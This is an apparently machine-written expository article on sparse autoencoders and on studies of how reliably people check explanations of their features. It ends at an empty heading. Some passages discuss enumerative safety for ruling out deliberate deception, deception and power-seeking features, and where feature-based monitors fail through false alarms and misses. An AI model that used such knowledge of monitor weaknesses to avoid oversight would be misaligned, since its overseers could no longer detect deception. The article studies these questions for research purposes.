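# How well people can check the features of sparse autoencoders and the explanations given for them

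## Sparse autoencoder features and what it means to check one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each direction is a feature, with a number for how strongly it is active on a given input. Researchers use SAEs mostly on language models, in the hope that people can make sense of the features where they can't make sense of the raw activity. The SAE does not label its features, so a person or another language model looks at what a feature responds to and writes a short explanation, such as "DNA sequences" or "errors in code". A reviewer then judges whether the explanation is right. Few studies have tested how well people do this. One difficulty is that "right" can mean several things.

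### From neurons to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns each token into a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and the next layer computes on that list. The list can be fairly short, with 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares the network's fixed parameters to the instructions of a compiled program, and the activations to its variables. To follow the instructions, a person has to know what the variables stand for, but a neural network's activations have no labels.

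The obvious first step is to read the numbers one at a time. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron. Some neurons respond to a single recognisable thing, but many don't. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, mention a neuron that responds to cat heads, fronts of cars and paws. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a neuron or feature that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues say they can't completely rule out that a cat's paw and the front of a car have something deep in common, but they think it simpler to suppose that the network has grouped unrelated things together.

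The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to many different things is superposition. A layer with 512 neurons has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but text contains far more than 512 things worth tracking, and nearly all of them are absent at any given moment. A network can therefore give each its own direction and let the directions overlap a little, because the overlap causes interference only on the rare occasions when two overlapping things appear together. Each neuron then carries a share of many different things. Bricken and colleagues also show that neurons would mix things even without any overlap. For example, a single on-off neuron might be used to predict the next token in four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron is on only for A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it is on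 for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron because it lowers the loss.

An SAE tries to recover the separate directions after the fact. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here f is the list of feature activations, much longer than x, and σ is usually the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, so x̂ is a weighted sum of directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small:

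loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, which adds λ to the loss for every unit of feature activation.

A toy example shows the trade-off. Let the activation vector be x = (3, 1.2, 1.6, 1), and let the SAE have six features. For simplicity, every encoder bias is −0.1, the decoder bias is zero, and the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, as in the SAEs of Cunningham and colleagues.

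| Feature | Direction | Direction · x | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | (0, 0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−0.6, 0, 0, 0.8) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 6 | (0, −1, 0, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |

Three features are active. Their weighted sum is x̂ = (2.9, 1.14, 1.52, 0.9), and its squared error from x is 0.03. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 × 5.7 = 0.057, so the loss is 0.087. The penalty matters because six directions in a four-number space can build the same vector in many ways. Activations of 3, 2.6, 1, 0.8, 0 and 1 would rebuild x exactly with five active features, but they add up to 8.4. The exact three-feature version (3, 2 and 1) adds up to 6, so the penalty favours it.

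Later SAEs vary this design. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making activations tiny and directions very long. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each feature its own threshold and penalizes the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations. Both kinds of SAE still produce a set of directions and a set of numbers.

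### What the reviewer looks at

Bricken and colleagues published a page for every feature they learned. Each page gives most prominence to the top examples, the snippets of text that activate the feature most strongly, with the active tokens in colour. Samples from weaker bands of activation appear further down and often look less consistent. The page also lists the output tokens that the feature promotes, or makes more likely to come next. The researchers find these by multiplying the feature's direction by the model's output weights. This works well in their one-layer model, but in a deeper model the layers in between can change the effect. Underlines mark the tokens whose prediction gets worse or better when the researchers ablate the feature, which means setting it to zero.

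On the page for Bricken and colleagues' feature A/1/2937, a reviewer finds long uppercase strings of the letters A, T, C and G, which immediately suggest the explanation "DNA sequences". The tokens the feature promotes, including AGT and GCC, fit that explanation. Bricken and colleagues then looked for cases where it fails. They wrote a crude DNA detector that scores how much more likely a string is to occur in a random sequence of those four letters than in ordinary text. It looks at two or more tokens at a time, because a single token such as CAT could be an ordinary word. As a yes-or-no signal, the detector had a correlation of 0.8 with the feature's activity, and all ten random examples with an activation above 6.0 were DNA.

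At weaker activations the feature and the detector often disagreed. The researchers read examples of these disagreements and found that in all but two, the feature was right and the detector was too strict. For example, the detector missed TGG AGT because of the space in the middle. In the string 5'-TCT, the feature was active on the punctuation before the bases. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that follow, so this activation was not an error. The feature also tends to miss the first few tokens of a sequence. A careful explanation would therefore be something like "DNA sequences and the marks that introduce them, from a few tokens in".

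This is about as good as checking gets, and it was possible because DNA is written in a few known letters that a simple detector can look for. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked such features because they are easy to analyse. A simple detector for text about fantasy games, to use their example, would be much harder to write.

### Three claims behind one explanation

A reviewer who approves "DNA sequences" as the explanation for a feature may mean that the explanation fits the activations, that the feature represents one thing, or that the model uses the feature as described. These claims are easy to confuse, and an explanation can fit the activations even when the other two claims are false.

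A list such as "citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text" may fit the neuron's activations very well, but however strong the evidence for that fit, the list does not describe a single concept.

The features for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols, show a subtler version of the problem. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 feature in a dictionary of 512 features and three in a dictionary of 4,096. Of the three, one responds more to letters, another responds more to digits, and the third at first followed no obvious rule. The token ICAgICAg, which decodes to six spaces, was the clue that the third feature responds to base64 strings that encode plain text. A reviewer who had labeled it "base64" would have been right about nearly everything on the page but would have missed what sets the feature apart. Whether the single feature in the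 smaller dictionary was one thing or three may depend on how many features the SAE has. A unit of the network's computation also need not be a unit to a human reader. Olah points out that defining features as properties of the input that people can articulate leaves out any that people don't understand.

An explanation can fit a feature well even if the model doesn't use the feature as described. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model, which scrambles whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. They still got neat features for single tokens such as "span" and "file". An explanation of one of these features could fit perfectly, but it would describe a regularity in the text passing through the model rather than anything the model had learned to do.

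Showing that a model uses a feature requires intervening on it. Templeton and colleagues studied a feature in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on a misspelt variable name in Python. It was also active on similar bugs in C and Scheme, division by zero and invalid inputs, but not on a typo in English prose. These observations support only the explanation "responds to errors in code", and Templeton and colleagues say explicitly that they don't show any effect on behaviour. When they then set the feature to three times its maximum on correct code, the model produced an error message for a bug that wasn't there. When they set it to a strongly negative value on faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have given without the bug. This is good evidence that the feature's direction has a meaningful effect on the rest of the network. It is weaker evidence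 about ordinary operation, because the feature never reaches three times its maximum on its own. Ablation on natural text, as in the DNA case, stays closer to what the model normally does.

### Specificity and sensitivity

Of the three claims, fit is the best suited to counting, and it requires two measures. Specificity is the share of a feature's activations that fit its explanation. Sensitivity is how often the feature is active on inputs that fit the explanation or resemble the feature's examples.

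Bricken and colleagues give the ingredients for an example in their feature for Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of their training tokens, and 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. Suppose that in a million tokens the feature is active on 1,000. (That last figure is an assumption for the sake of the table, and the sensitivity below depends on it.)

| | Arabic script | Other text | Total |
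|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 810 | 190 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 490 | 998,510 | 999,000 |
| Total | 1,300 | 998,700 | 1,000,000 |

Specificity, calculated from the top row, is 810 / 1,000, or 81 per cent. Sensitivity, calculated from the left-hand column, is 810 / 1,300, or 62 per cent. SAE researchers use these terms for what statisticians call precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" has a different meaning. Here it would be the share of text without the concept on which the feature stays off, which is 998,510 / 998,700, or 99.98 per cent. Almost any feature for a rare concept would score that well on the medical measure.

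Even the 81 per cent is an average over very different cases. Only 25 per cent of tokens are in Arabic script when the Arabic feature is barely active, compared with 98 per cent when its activation is above 5. A specificity figure therefore means little unless the range of activations it covers is also given.

Sensitivity is harder to see. A feature page collects places where the feature is active, so a reviewer can notice false alarms there, but the misses are elsewhere in the corpus. The Arabic feature is inactive on the common prefix "al-", where a different Arabic feature is active instead. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that is active almost only on apostrophes but misses many of them, including those in "we'll" and "don't", which have their own features. A reviewer reading either page from the top would have had little reason to suspect these misses. Misses are also ambiguous,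 since the explanation may be too broad or the SAE may have divided one concept among several features.

For abstract concepts, specificity is easier to measure in practice than sensitivity. Templeton and colleagues had a language model grade about a thousand activations of each of four chosen features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match), which gives a usable measure of specificity. They report more difficulty with sensitivity, because it requires an unbiased sample of text about the concept, and nobody has a good way to produce one. To check a Golden Gate Bridge feature, they fed the model the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. The feature was strongly active on every example they show, which is some evidence of its sensitivity but little evidence about features for deception or sarcasm.

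### Dictionary width and enumerative safety

The number of features in an SAE is its dictionary width. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely in 2023 had 4,096 features, of which 168 were never active on 100 million examples and another 292 were almost never active. Their widest dictionary had 131,072 features. In 2024 OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, and Templeton and colleagues trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest of these three were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves around 12 million that a reviewer could assess.

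Recent open releases tend to have narrower dictionaries but many more of them. He et al. list widths of 32,000 and 128,000 for Llama Scope, 16,000 to 256,000 for Gemma Scope and its successor, 32,000 to 80,000 for Qwen-Scope, and 16,000 and 65,000 for their own release. These releases include a separate SAE for each layer, and often for several places within a layer. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model by current standards, has 28 layers, so three dictionaries of 65,000 features per layer give about 5.5 million features.

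In their 2022 writing on superposition, Anthropic researchers gave a reason for checking every feature. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive, including harmful things that nobody had thought to test for. Tests of behaviour cover only the inputs that somebody tried, but if a model's activity breaks down into a finite list of features, people can in principle check the whole list. Cunningham and colleagues call this "enumerative safety". Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, repeats the hope that a complete set of features would "in some sense" give people a way to examine all of a model's behaviour, and he calls it a "vague, highly speculative idea".

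Someone going down the list of a model's features should expect to find some for deception, because a model that knows much about the world needs some way to represent lying. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, but they warn against reading much into this, since knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The 2022 proposal already allowed for this and aimed at a subtler result, for instance that no deception feature takes part in certain of the model's computations. A page of top examples offers little support for such a claim, because the claim is about how the model uses the feature.

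The list of features would also have to be complete, and so far it isn't. Templeton and colleagues describe their set of features as incomplete, and their SAE reconstructions account for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. In the much smaller model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the 4,096 features recover 79 per cent of what the layer contributes to prediction. A reviewer could approve every feature in either dictionary without having examined what the features leave out.

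## Tests of whether a person understands a feature

A reviewer may approve an explanation because they understand the feature, or only because the explanation fits the examples they were shown. Researchers have used several tests to distinguish the two. Unlike a rating, the answer a reviewer gives in most of these tests can be checked against the feature's recorded activity.

| Test | What the reviewer sees | What the reviewer does | Score expected from guessing |
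|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | A page of examples for one feature | Forms an explanation and grades it | None, because there is no right answer |
| Prediction | An explanation and some new passages | Picks the passages that activate the feature | 50 per cent, if half of them do |
| Intruder | Five passages, four of which activate the feature | Picks the one that doesn't | 20 per cent |
| Forced choice | Images that activate a unit strongly and weakly, then two new images | Picks the new image that activates it more | 50 per cent in theory |

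### Rating a feature

Bricken and colleagues used human ratings to find out how interpretable a typical feature is, because they had no measure they trusted more. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored a random set of features and neurons from their one-layer language model without knowing which were which. The researchers divided the activation range of each feature and neuron into 11 equal intervals, and Jermyn scored intervals separately so that a feature couldn't earn a good score on its top examples alone. In total, he scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons.

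For each feature he formed an explanation from the tokens it promotes and from examples in all the intervals. He then gave points under five headings:

| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| How confident is the rater in the explanation? | 0 to 3 |
| How well do the strongly active tokens fit it? | 0 to 5 |
| How well do the promoted output tokens fit it? | 0 to 3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, do their effects differ clearly in size from the effects of those that do? | 0 or 1 |
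| How specific is the explanation? | 0 to 3 |

The maximum is 14 points, not 15, because a feature can earn the point for separation only if it has lost a point for its promoted tokens. "Specific" has its everyday meaning here, so "DNA sequences" is a more specific explanation than "strings of capital letters", regardless of what share of the activations each fits.

The median interval from a feature scored 12 out of 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. Leniency would have raised the neurons' scores too, so the gap is good evidence that features are easier to make sense of than neurons. The score of 12 alone is weaker evidence that he understood the features, because he helped write the rubric and judged each explanation against the same examples he had used to form it. Six of the 14 points are also for confidence and specificity, and a wrong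 explanation can score as well on those as a right one.

Bricken and colleagues also rated features from the model whose weights they had shuffled. Some scored 0, like the neurons, but others formed a separate cluster with higher scores. That cluster still scored below the trained model's features, partly because its features got no points for the tokens they promoted. A feature can still score 11 without those points, and Bricken and colleagues "very subjectively" regard anything above 8 as quite interpretable, so even a feature from the shuffled model could get a good rating.

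Researchers have also used ratings to compare kinds of SAE. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues tested a "gated" SAE, which computes whether a feature is active separately from how active it is, against the ordinary kind. Five raters judged 150 features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 features from Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order, without being shown which SAE each came from. Each rater decided whether any explanation accounted for a feature's behaviour, especially on its top examples, wrote the explanation down, and said whether the feature was interpretable ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No").

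With those answers scored as 2, 1 and 0, the gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, equivalent to a one-step advantage in 13 of every 100 pairs. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26. The one-sided p-value was .060, so a difference at least this large would occur about 6 per cent of the time if gated features were no better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are at least comparable, but that they can't definitely say the gated features are more interpretable.

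Members of the same group later ran a similar study on Gemma 2 9B, with gated SAEs and two newer designs, JumpReLU and TopK. Five raters each judged one feature from each of 81 SAEs, for a total of 405 ratings. This time they saw examples from the whole range of activation and were asked whether the feature was mostly monosemantic. The three designs got similar ratings.

None of these studies had a way to detect when a rater misunderstood a feature. A rater who thought the feature for base64-encoded plain text responded to all base64 would have given it high marks for confidence and consistency. For the same reason, a tie between two SAE designs could mean that their features are equally easy to understand or that the raters were equally easy to satisfy. Ratings can separate features that suggest an explanation from those that don't, but they can't be used to estimate how often the explanations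 are right.

### Predicting where a feature is active

Researchers can test whether a reviewer understands a feature by comparing the reviewer's predictions of where it activates with its recorded activations. In detection, the simplest version of this test, the reviewer uses an explanation to pick out the new passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, the reviewer judges whether marked tokens fit the explanation. In simulation, the reviewer predicts the feature's activation on every token, which is demanding for a person.

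*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a detection test with three people recruited at a university. The 30 features came from SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model. For each feature, a participant read 15 passages with the active tokens highlighted and summed up in one sentence what the feature responds to. The participant then read 15 new passages and listed the ones where they expected the feature to activate on at least one token. Each person made 450 predictions.

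Jin and colleagues ran the study to check GPT-5-mini, a language model that did the same task on a larger scale. They therefore report how often people gave the same answer as the model, which was 97.3 per cent of the time, rather than how often people were right. GPT-5-mini was right about 92 per cent of the time on larger samples of features from the same two kinds of SAE. Since the answers were yes or no and people disagreed with the model on 2.7 per cent of the passages, their accuracy can't differ from the model's by more than 2.7 points. If the 30 features were typical of the larger samples, people were right on roughly 89 to 95 per cent of the passages.

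That is less impressive than it looks, because many of the passages are easy to reject. Jin and colleagues print one full set of test passages, for a feature that responds to words for round shapes. Six of the 15 contain "round" or "circular". The other nine are about topics such as Facebook, stock-market traders and the Philadelphia Eagles. A person who answered "none" for every passage without reading it would be right on about nine of the 15, or 60 per cent. Only one passage tests the explanation much, because it uses "round" in a different sense, for the eleventh round of a racing season. Someone could get every passage of that sort wrong and still do well overall.

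The participants also worked from their own explanations, so the study tested their grasp of the features, not the quality of someone else's description. Reviewers more often have to judge explanations written by a language model. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), who work at Doctolib, tested people on such explanations in *Explanations that Transfer*. Doctolib trained SAEs for a medical search system, which turns each text into a single vector, called an embedding, and looks for documents whose embeddings resemble the query's. Because the SAEs break up one vector per text, their features stand for topics such as "kidney stones" or "infant health" rather than particular tokens.

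Five medical experts read explanations of 30 features, along with 30 passages, of which 15 activated the feature in question and 15 did not. They rated whether each passage activated the feature on a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". When Bouchacourt and Brison averaged the five experts' ratings, the group was right on 27 passages, or 90 per cent. In all three mistakes, the feature was active but the experts on average thought it was not.

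There are three reasons not to expect a single reviewer to reach 90 per cent on an ordinary feature. The figure comes from averaging five people's answers, and the average tends to be more accurate than any one person. It is also based on only 30 passages, and the 95 per cent confidence interval around 27 out of 30 runs from about 73 to 98 per cent. The most serious problem is that Bouchacourt and Brison drew the 30 features at random from the 60 that had scored best when a language model made the predictions. For the features in general, the language model's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.44 with the features' activity, even on the collection of texts used to train the SAE. The experts' averaged answers reached 0.81 on the chosen features. The two correlations aren't strictly comparable, since the first is an average over features and the second pools them, but the selection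 must account for some of the difference.

The even split between active and inactive passages also makes the explanations look better than they would on real text. Judged by the experts' answers, 12 of the 15 active passages fit the explanation, a specificity of 80 per cent. The features were active on all 12 passages that fit, so sensitivity looks perfect. But in real text, inactive passages far outnumber active ones. In the paper's main SAE, 64 of the 3,072 features are active on each text, so an average feature is active on about 2 per cent of texts. Suppose that one inactive text in a hundred also fits the explanation. The feature would then be active on only about 63 per cent of the texts that fit. Fifteen inactive passages are far too few to rule out such a rate.

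### Finding the intruder

When a reviewer predicts badly from an explanation, either the feature or the explanation may be at fault. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removes the explanation to separate the two. It counts a feature as interpretable if a person can intuitively grasp what activates it, even if they couldn't put it into words. Its test adapts one that Chang and colleagues published in 2009 for topic models, programs that sort words into topics. In the original test, people had to find the word that didn't belong.

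In the version for SAEs, the reviewer sees five passages of 32 tokens each. Four activate the feature, and all four come from the same tenth of its activation range. The fifth, the intruder, activates other features but not this one. The researchers mark the tokens that activate the feature in the four real examples. The intruder has none, so they mark about the same number of its tokens at random. The reviewer tries to pick the intruder, and would be right 20 per cent of the time by guessing.

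Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a very small language model with 135 million parameters. They picked the right passage 65 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent when the examples came from the top of the activation range. They scored over 80 per cent on a third of the features and below 30 per cent, hardly better than guessing, on one in seven. On the remaining features, about half of the total, they seem to have grasped part of the pattern or recognised it only some of the time.

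These results are among the more informative in the field, because the answers could be wrong and the features weren't picked for scoring well. But the people who took the test had designed it and work with SAE features for a living, so someone new to the task would probably do worse. The test-takers also saw each feature some 10 to 20 times and could learn from earlier trials what it responds to, though Paulo and Belrose shuffled the order to limit this. The repetition isn't obviously a flaw, because a reviewer in ordinary work would also look at more than four examples.

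With so few trials, the scores of individual features are imprecise. A person who guesses on all ten trials will get three or more right about a third of the time. People may therefore have understood nothing about some of the features that scored 30 or 40 per cent, and the share that scored below 30 per cent, one in seven, is only a rough estimate of how many features people failed to understand.

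A reviewer also needs only a rough idea of the feature to pick out the intruder, because the intruder is an unrelated passage. Someone who believed that the feature for base64-encoded plain text responded to all base64 would still find the intruder nearly every time, because the intruder would almost never be another kind of base64. To catch that mistake, the researchers would have to choose intruders that are similar to the feature's real examples. They would have to choose the inactive passages in a detection test the same way.

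### Agreement between reviewers

Scores like these would mean little if they depended on who took the test. On a smaller set of 40 features, Paulo and Belrose compared two people's accuracy on each feature and found a correlation of 0.87. However, each feature had only three to five trials. With four trials, one lucky guess raises a person's score by 25 percentage points. A correlation of 0.87 would be hard to reach with such coarse scores unless the two people saw the same sets of passages, in which case some of the agreement probably comes from sets that were easy for anybody. The correlation also measures only whether the two people found the same features hard. They could have had different ideas of what a feature responds to and still have succeeded on it equally often.

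In the detection test of Jin and colleagues, each of the three participants gave the same answer as GPT-5-mini on about 97 per cent of the passages. Any two participants could therefore have disagreed with each other on at most about 6 per cent, so they must have agreed on at least about 94 per cent. If two people each said yes to 40 per cent of the passages at random, they would agree by chance on 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of them. The participants' agreement was far higher than that, at least for passages as easy as these.

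Agreement between raters is mostly unknown. Jermyn worked alone, and in the study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues each feature had a single rater, so their data can't show whether one rater's "Yes" corresponds to another's "Maybe". They compared gated and ordinary features only within the same rater, which keeps differences in strictness from skewing the comparison between designs. But this doesn't show whether a second person would have called the same features interpretable.

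### What counts as chance

Researchers who study vision models ran tests of this kind before SAEs became popular, and their experience shows that the apparent guessing rate can be wrong. Borowski and colleagues showed people the images that activated a neuron most and least, then asked which of two new images also activated it strongly. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to nine models, with 80 units from each. People were right 83 per cent of the time for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 80 per cent for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Guessing between two images should give 50 per cent.

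Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked this assumption on the same two models. They replaced the most activating images with images from the middle of the ranking (number 25,000 out of 50,000), which carry little or no information about what the neuron responds to. People should then have scored 50 per cent. For ResNet-50, 62 participants got 60.0 per cent of 2,480 trials right, and for ViT-B/32, 46 participants got 53.6 per cent of 1,840 right. Both scores are higher than luck can plausibly explain.

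Colin and colleagues attribute the excess to elimination. Participants could still see the least activating images, which showed what the neuron did not respond to. If those images are full of corn and one of the two new images shows corn, the other is more likely to be correct, and a person can choose it without knowing what the neuron does respond to.

A simple correction shows how much this matters. Suppose that a person knows the answer on a share k of the trials and scores at the guessing rate c on the rest. The overall score s is then

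s = k + (1 − k)c

and solving for k gives

k = (s − c) / (1 − c)

With c at 0.5, the share of trials on which people knew the answer is 0.66 for ResNet-50 and 0.60 for ViT-B/32, so ResNet-50 appears easier to understand. With the guessing rates from the control experiment, the results are

ResNet-50: (0.83 − 0.600) / (1 − 0.600) = 0.575

ViT-B/32: (0.80 − 0.536) / (1 − 0.536) = 0.569

ResNet-50's lead disappears once the scores are corrected for guessing. Colin and colleagues say that the ranking reverses, because they only subtract the guessing rate from each score. That puts ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline (they give 27) and ResNet-50 23 points above. But the highest possible gain over the baseline was 40 points for ResNet-50 and 46 for ViT-B/32, and dividing each gain by its maximum gives a tie. Colin and colleagues are still right that raw scores from this test can't rank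 models, because the guessing rate differs from one model to another.

Reviewers might be able to guess the intruder from its marks, even though the test shows no separate set of inactive examples that would allow the kind of elimination Colin and colleagues describe. The marks in the four real examples fall on tokens that activate the feature, perhaps four words for round shapes, whereas those in the intruder fall anywhere, perhaps on "the" and half of a surname. A reviewer might spot the senseless marks without having any idea what the other four passages have in common. A control could use four passages that activate four different features, each with its real marks, and a fifth passage with random marks. If people picked the fifth more than 20 per cent of the time, the marks would be giving it away. Paulo and Belrose report no such control, so 20 per cent is best treated as the minimum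 for the true guessing rate.

### The accuracy these studies support

The table applies the correction to each accuracy figure for which there is a usable guessing rate.

| Study | What people judged | Score (%) | Guessing rate (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | 56 features of a small language model, all activation strengths | 65 | 20 | 56 |
| Paulo and Belrose | The same features, strongest activations | 78 | 20 | 73 |
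| Bouchacourt and Brison | 30 features of medical text embeddings, from the 60 best scored | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, with the control by Colin and colleagues | Neurons of ResNet-50 | 83 | 60.0 | 57.5 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, with the control by Colin and colleagues | Neurons of ViT-B/32 | 80 | 53.6 | 56.9 |

The correction assumes that people either know the answer or guess blindly, but often they half know it. A reviewer who always narrows five passages down to the correct one and one other, then guesses, will score 50 per cent on average. The formula converts that score into knowing the answer on 37.5 per cent of trials, when the reviewer never knew it. The corrected figures should therefore be used only for rough comparisons between tests with different guessing rates.

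For an unselected feature of a small language model, the best estimate is that an expert can tell an unrelated passage from real examples about two times in three, and nearly four times in five when the examples are strong. For features that already have a good automatic score and a written explanation, a panel of experts can reach about 90 per cent. The 89 to 95 per cent inferred from Jin and colleagues is consistent with this, but most of their passages were easy to reject. The numbers for vision models come from neurons, so they are mainly useful for learning about the test.

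These figures measure how well people tell a feature's inputs from mostly unrelated material, not how often a reviewer would notice that an explanation is slightly too broad or too narrow. The language models behind the accuracy figures are small, and the features the papers describe are for things like round shapes and kidney stones. The studies give no accuracy figure for features of a large commercial model, or for features that are supposed to stand for something like deception, where it is much harder to say which passages should count.

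## What the strongest examples hide

A careful reviewer can read a feature page correctly and still approve a wrong explanation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". The reviewer reads five top examples, which all contain "2000", and five random passages, which mention neither year and on which the neuron is inactive. All ten passages fit the explanation, so the reviewer approves it.

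Only a passage containing "2001" could expose the mistake. If one passage in 1,000 contains it, the chance of finding one among five random passages is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. Reading 100 random passages would raise the chance only to about 10 per cent, so the reviewer needs passages from a different source. Other mistakes are just as hard to find by reading more of the same kind of passage, because the evidence against them is in weak activations, in other kinds of text or in the model's output.

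### Weak activations

The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet is the best-known SAE feature. Its strongest activations are nearly all on references to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues note that some of its weaker activations are on other tourist attractions, similar bridges and other monuments. They also plotted the language model's grades for specificity against the strength of each activation. Strong activations all got high grades, but weak ones often didn't.

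*Scaling Monosemanticity* presents the plot as evidence for the explanation. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that few of the activations are strong. Text at the median activation is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own grading. The post estimates that under 10 per cent of activations fit the name. This estimate comes from reading a graph by eye, but even if the true share were twice as high, the name would describe a small minority of the places where the feature is active.

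One reply to the post objects that strong activations matter more, since removing weak ones harms the model's predictions less. It proposes weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose 10 per cent of a feature's activations fit its name and are on average eight times as strong as the rest. Weighted by strength, they would make up 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47 per cent, of the feature's total activation.

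Which figure matters depends on how the reviewer will use the name. For steering the model, strong activations matter, and the name fits them well. In the demonstration described in Anthropic's *golden gate claude*, turning the feature up made the model's replies focus on the bridge. For monitoring the model, weak activations matter too. The LessWrong post gives the example of shutting a model down whenever its "code error" feature is active. This would cause many false alarms, and raising the threshold to reduce them would let some real errors through.

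Reviewers can close this gap by reading samples from the whole range of activation, but what they see depends on how the samples are chosen. Suppose that 90 per cent of a feature's activations are below 30 per cent of its maximum. If a page shows one example from each of ten equally wide bands of activation strength, seven of the ten examples come from the strongest tenth of the activations. If it shows one example from each tenth of the activations, only one does. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open tools for explaining features, samples by tenths in its detection test and adds random passages on which the feature is inactive. The LessWrong post suggests the simpler fix of printing beside each band the share of activations it contains.

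A reviewer can tell from ten examples, one from each tenth of a feature's activations, that a name fits only a small minority of them. Measuring specificity takes more reading. If the name fits about half of the activations, a reviewer needs about 100 random ones to estimate that share to within 10 percentage points. Each one also takes more thought than a top example, because weak examples show the pattern less clearly, as people's lower scores on them in the intruder test suggest.

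### The choice of text

Even a sample from the whole range covers only the text collection it comes from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how much this can matter in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, two years before SAEs became popular. They looked for the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the final layer of BERT, an early language model from Google.

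The sentences from Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described someone taking an object out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. A reviewer who saw only one of these collections would have had a clear explanation and ten sentences to support it. Across four collections, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

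They also tried random directions in BERT's activation space, and there is no reason to think the model uses these directions. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained top examples or a random selection.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% |
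| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A consistent set of top examples was therefore no evidence that a neuron was special. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the consistency partly to the layout of the activation space. BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region of the space, so a different collection supplies different neighbours.

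SAE features should be less prone to this than BERT's neurons, because training selects directions that are active on few inputs, and the BERT study used a single vector for a whole sentence. But it can still happen with SAE features. Neuronpedia, a website with pages for SAE features, lists four machine-written explanations for one feature of Gemma-2-2B. One is about the Golden Gate landmark in San Francisco, and the other three are about the word "Golden" in the names of awards, sports teams and the like. A reviewer who checked the Golden Gate explanation on travel writing would probably approve it.

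The remedy is to repeat the check on several dissimilar datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. With four datasets, the reviewer has four times as much to read and may have to find one explanation for four apparent patterns. Including a few pages of examples for random directions, without telling the reviewer which they are, would show how often reviewers find meaning where there is probably none.

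### Missed cases

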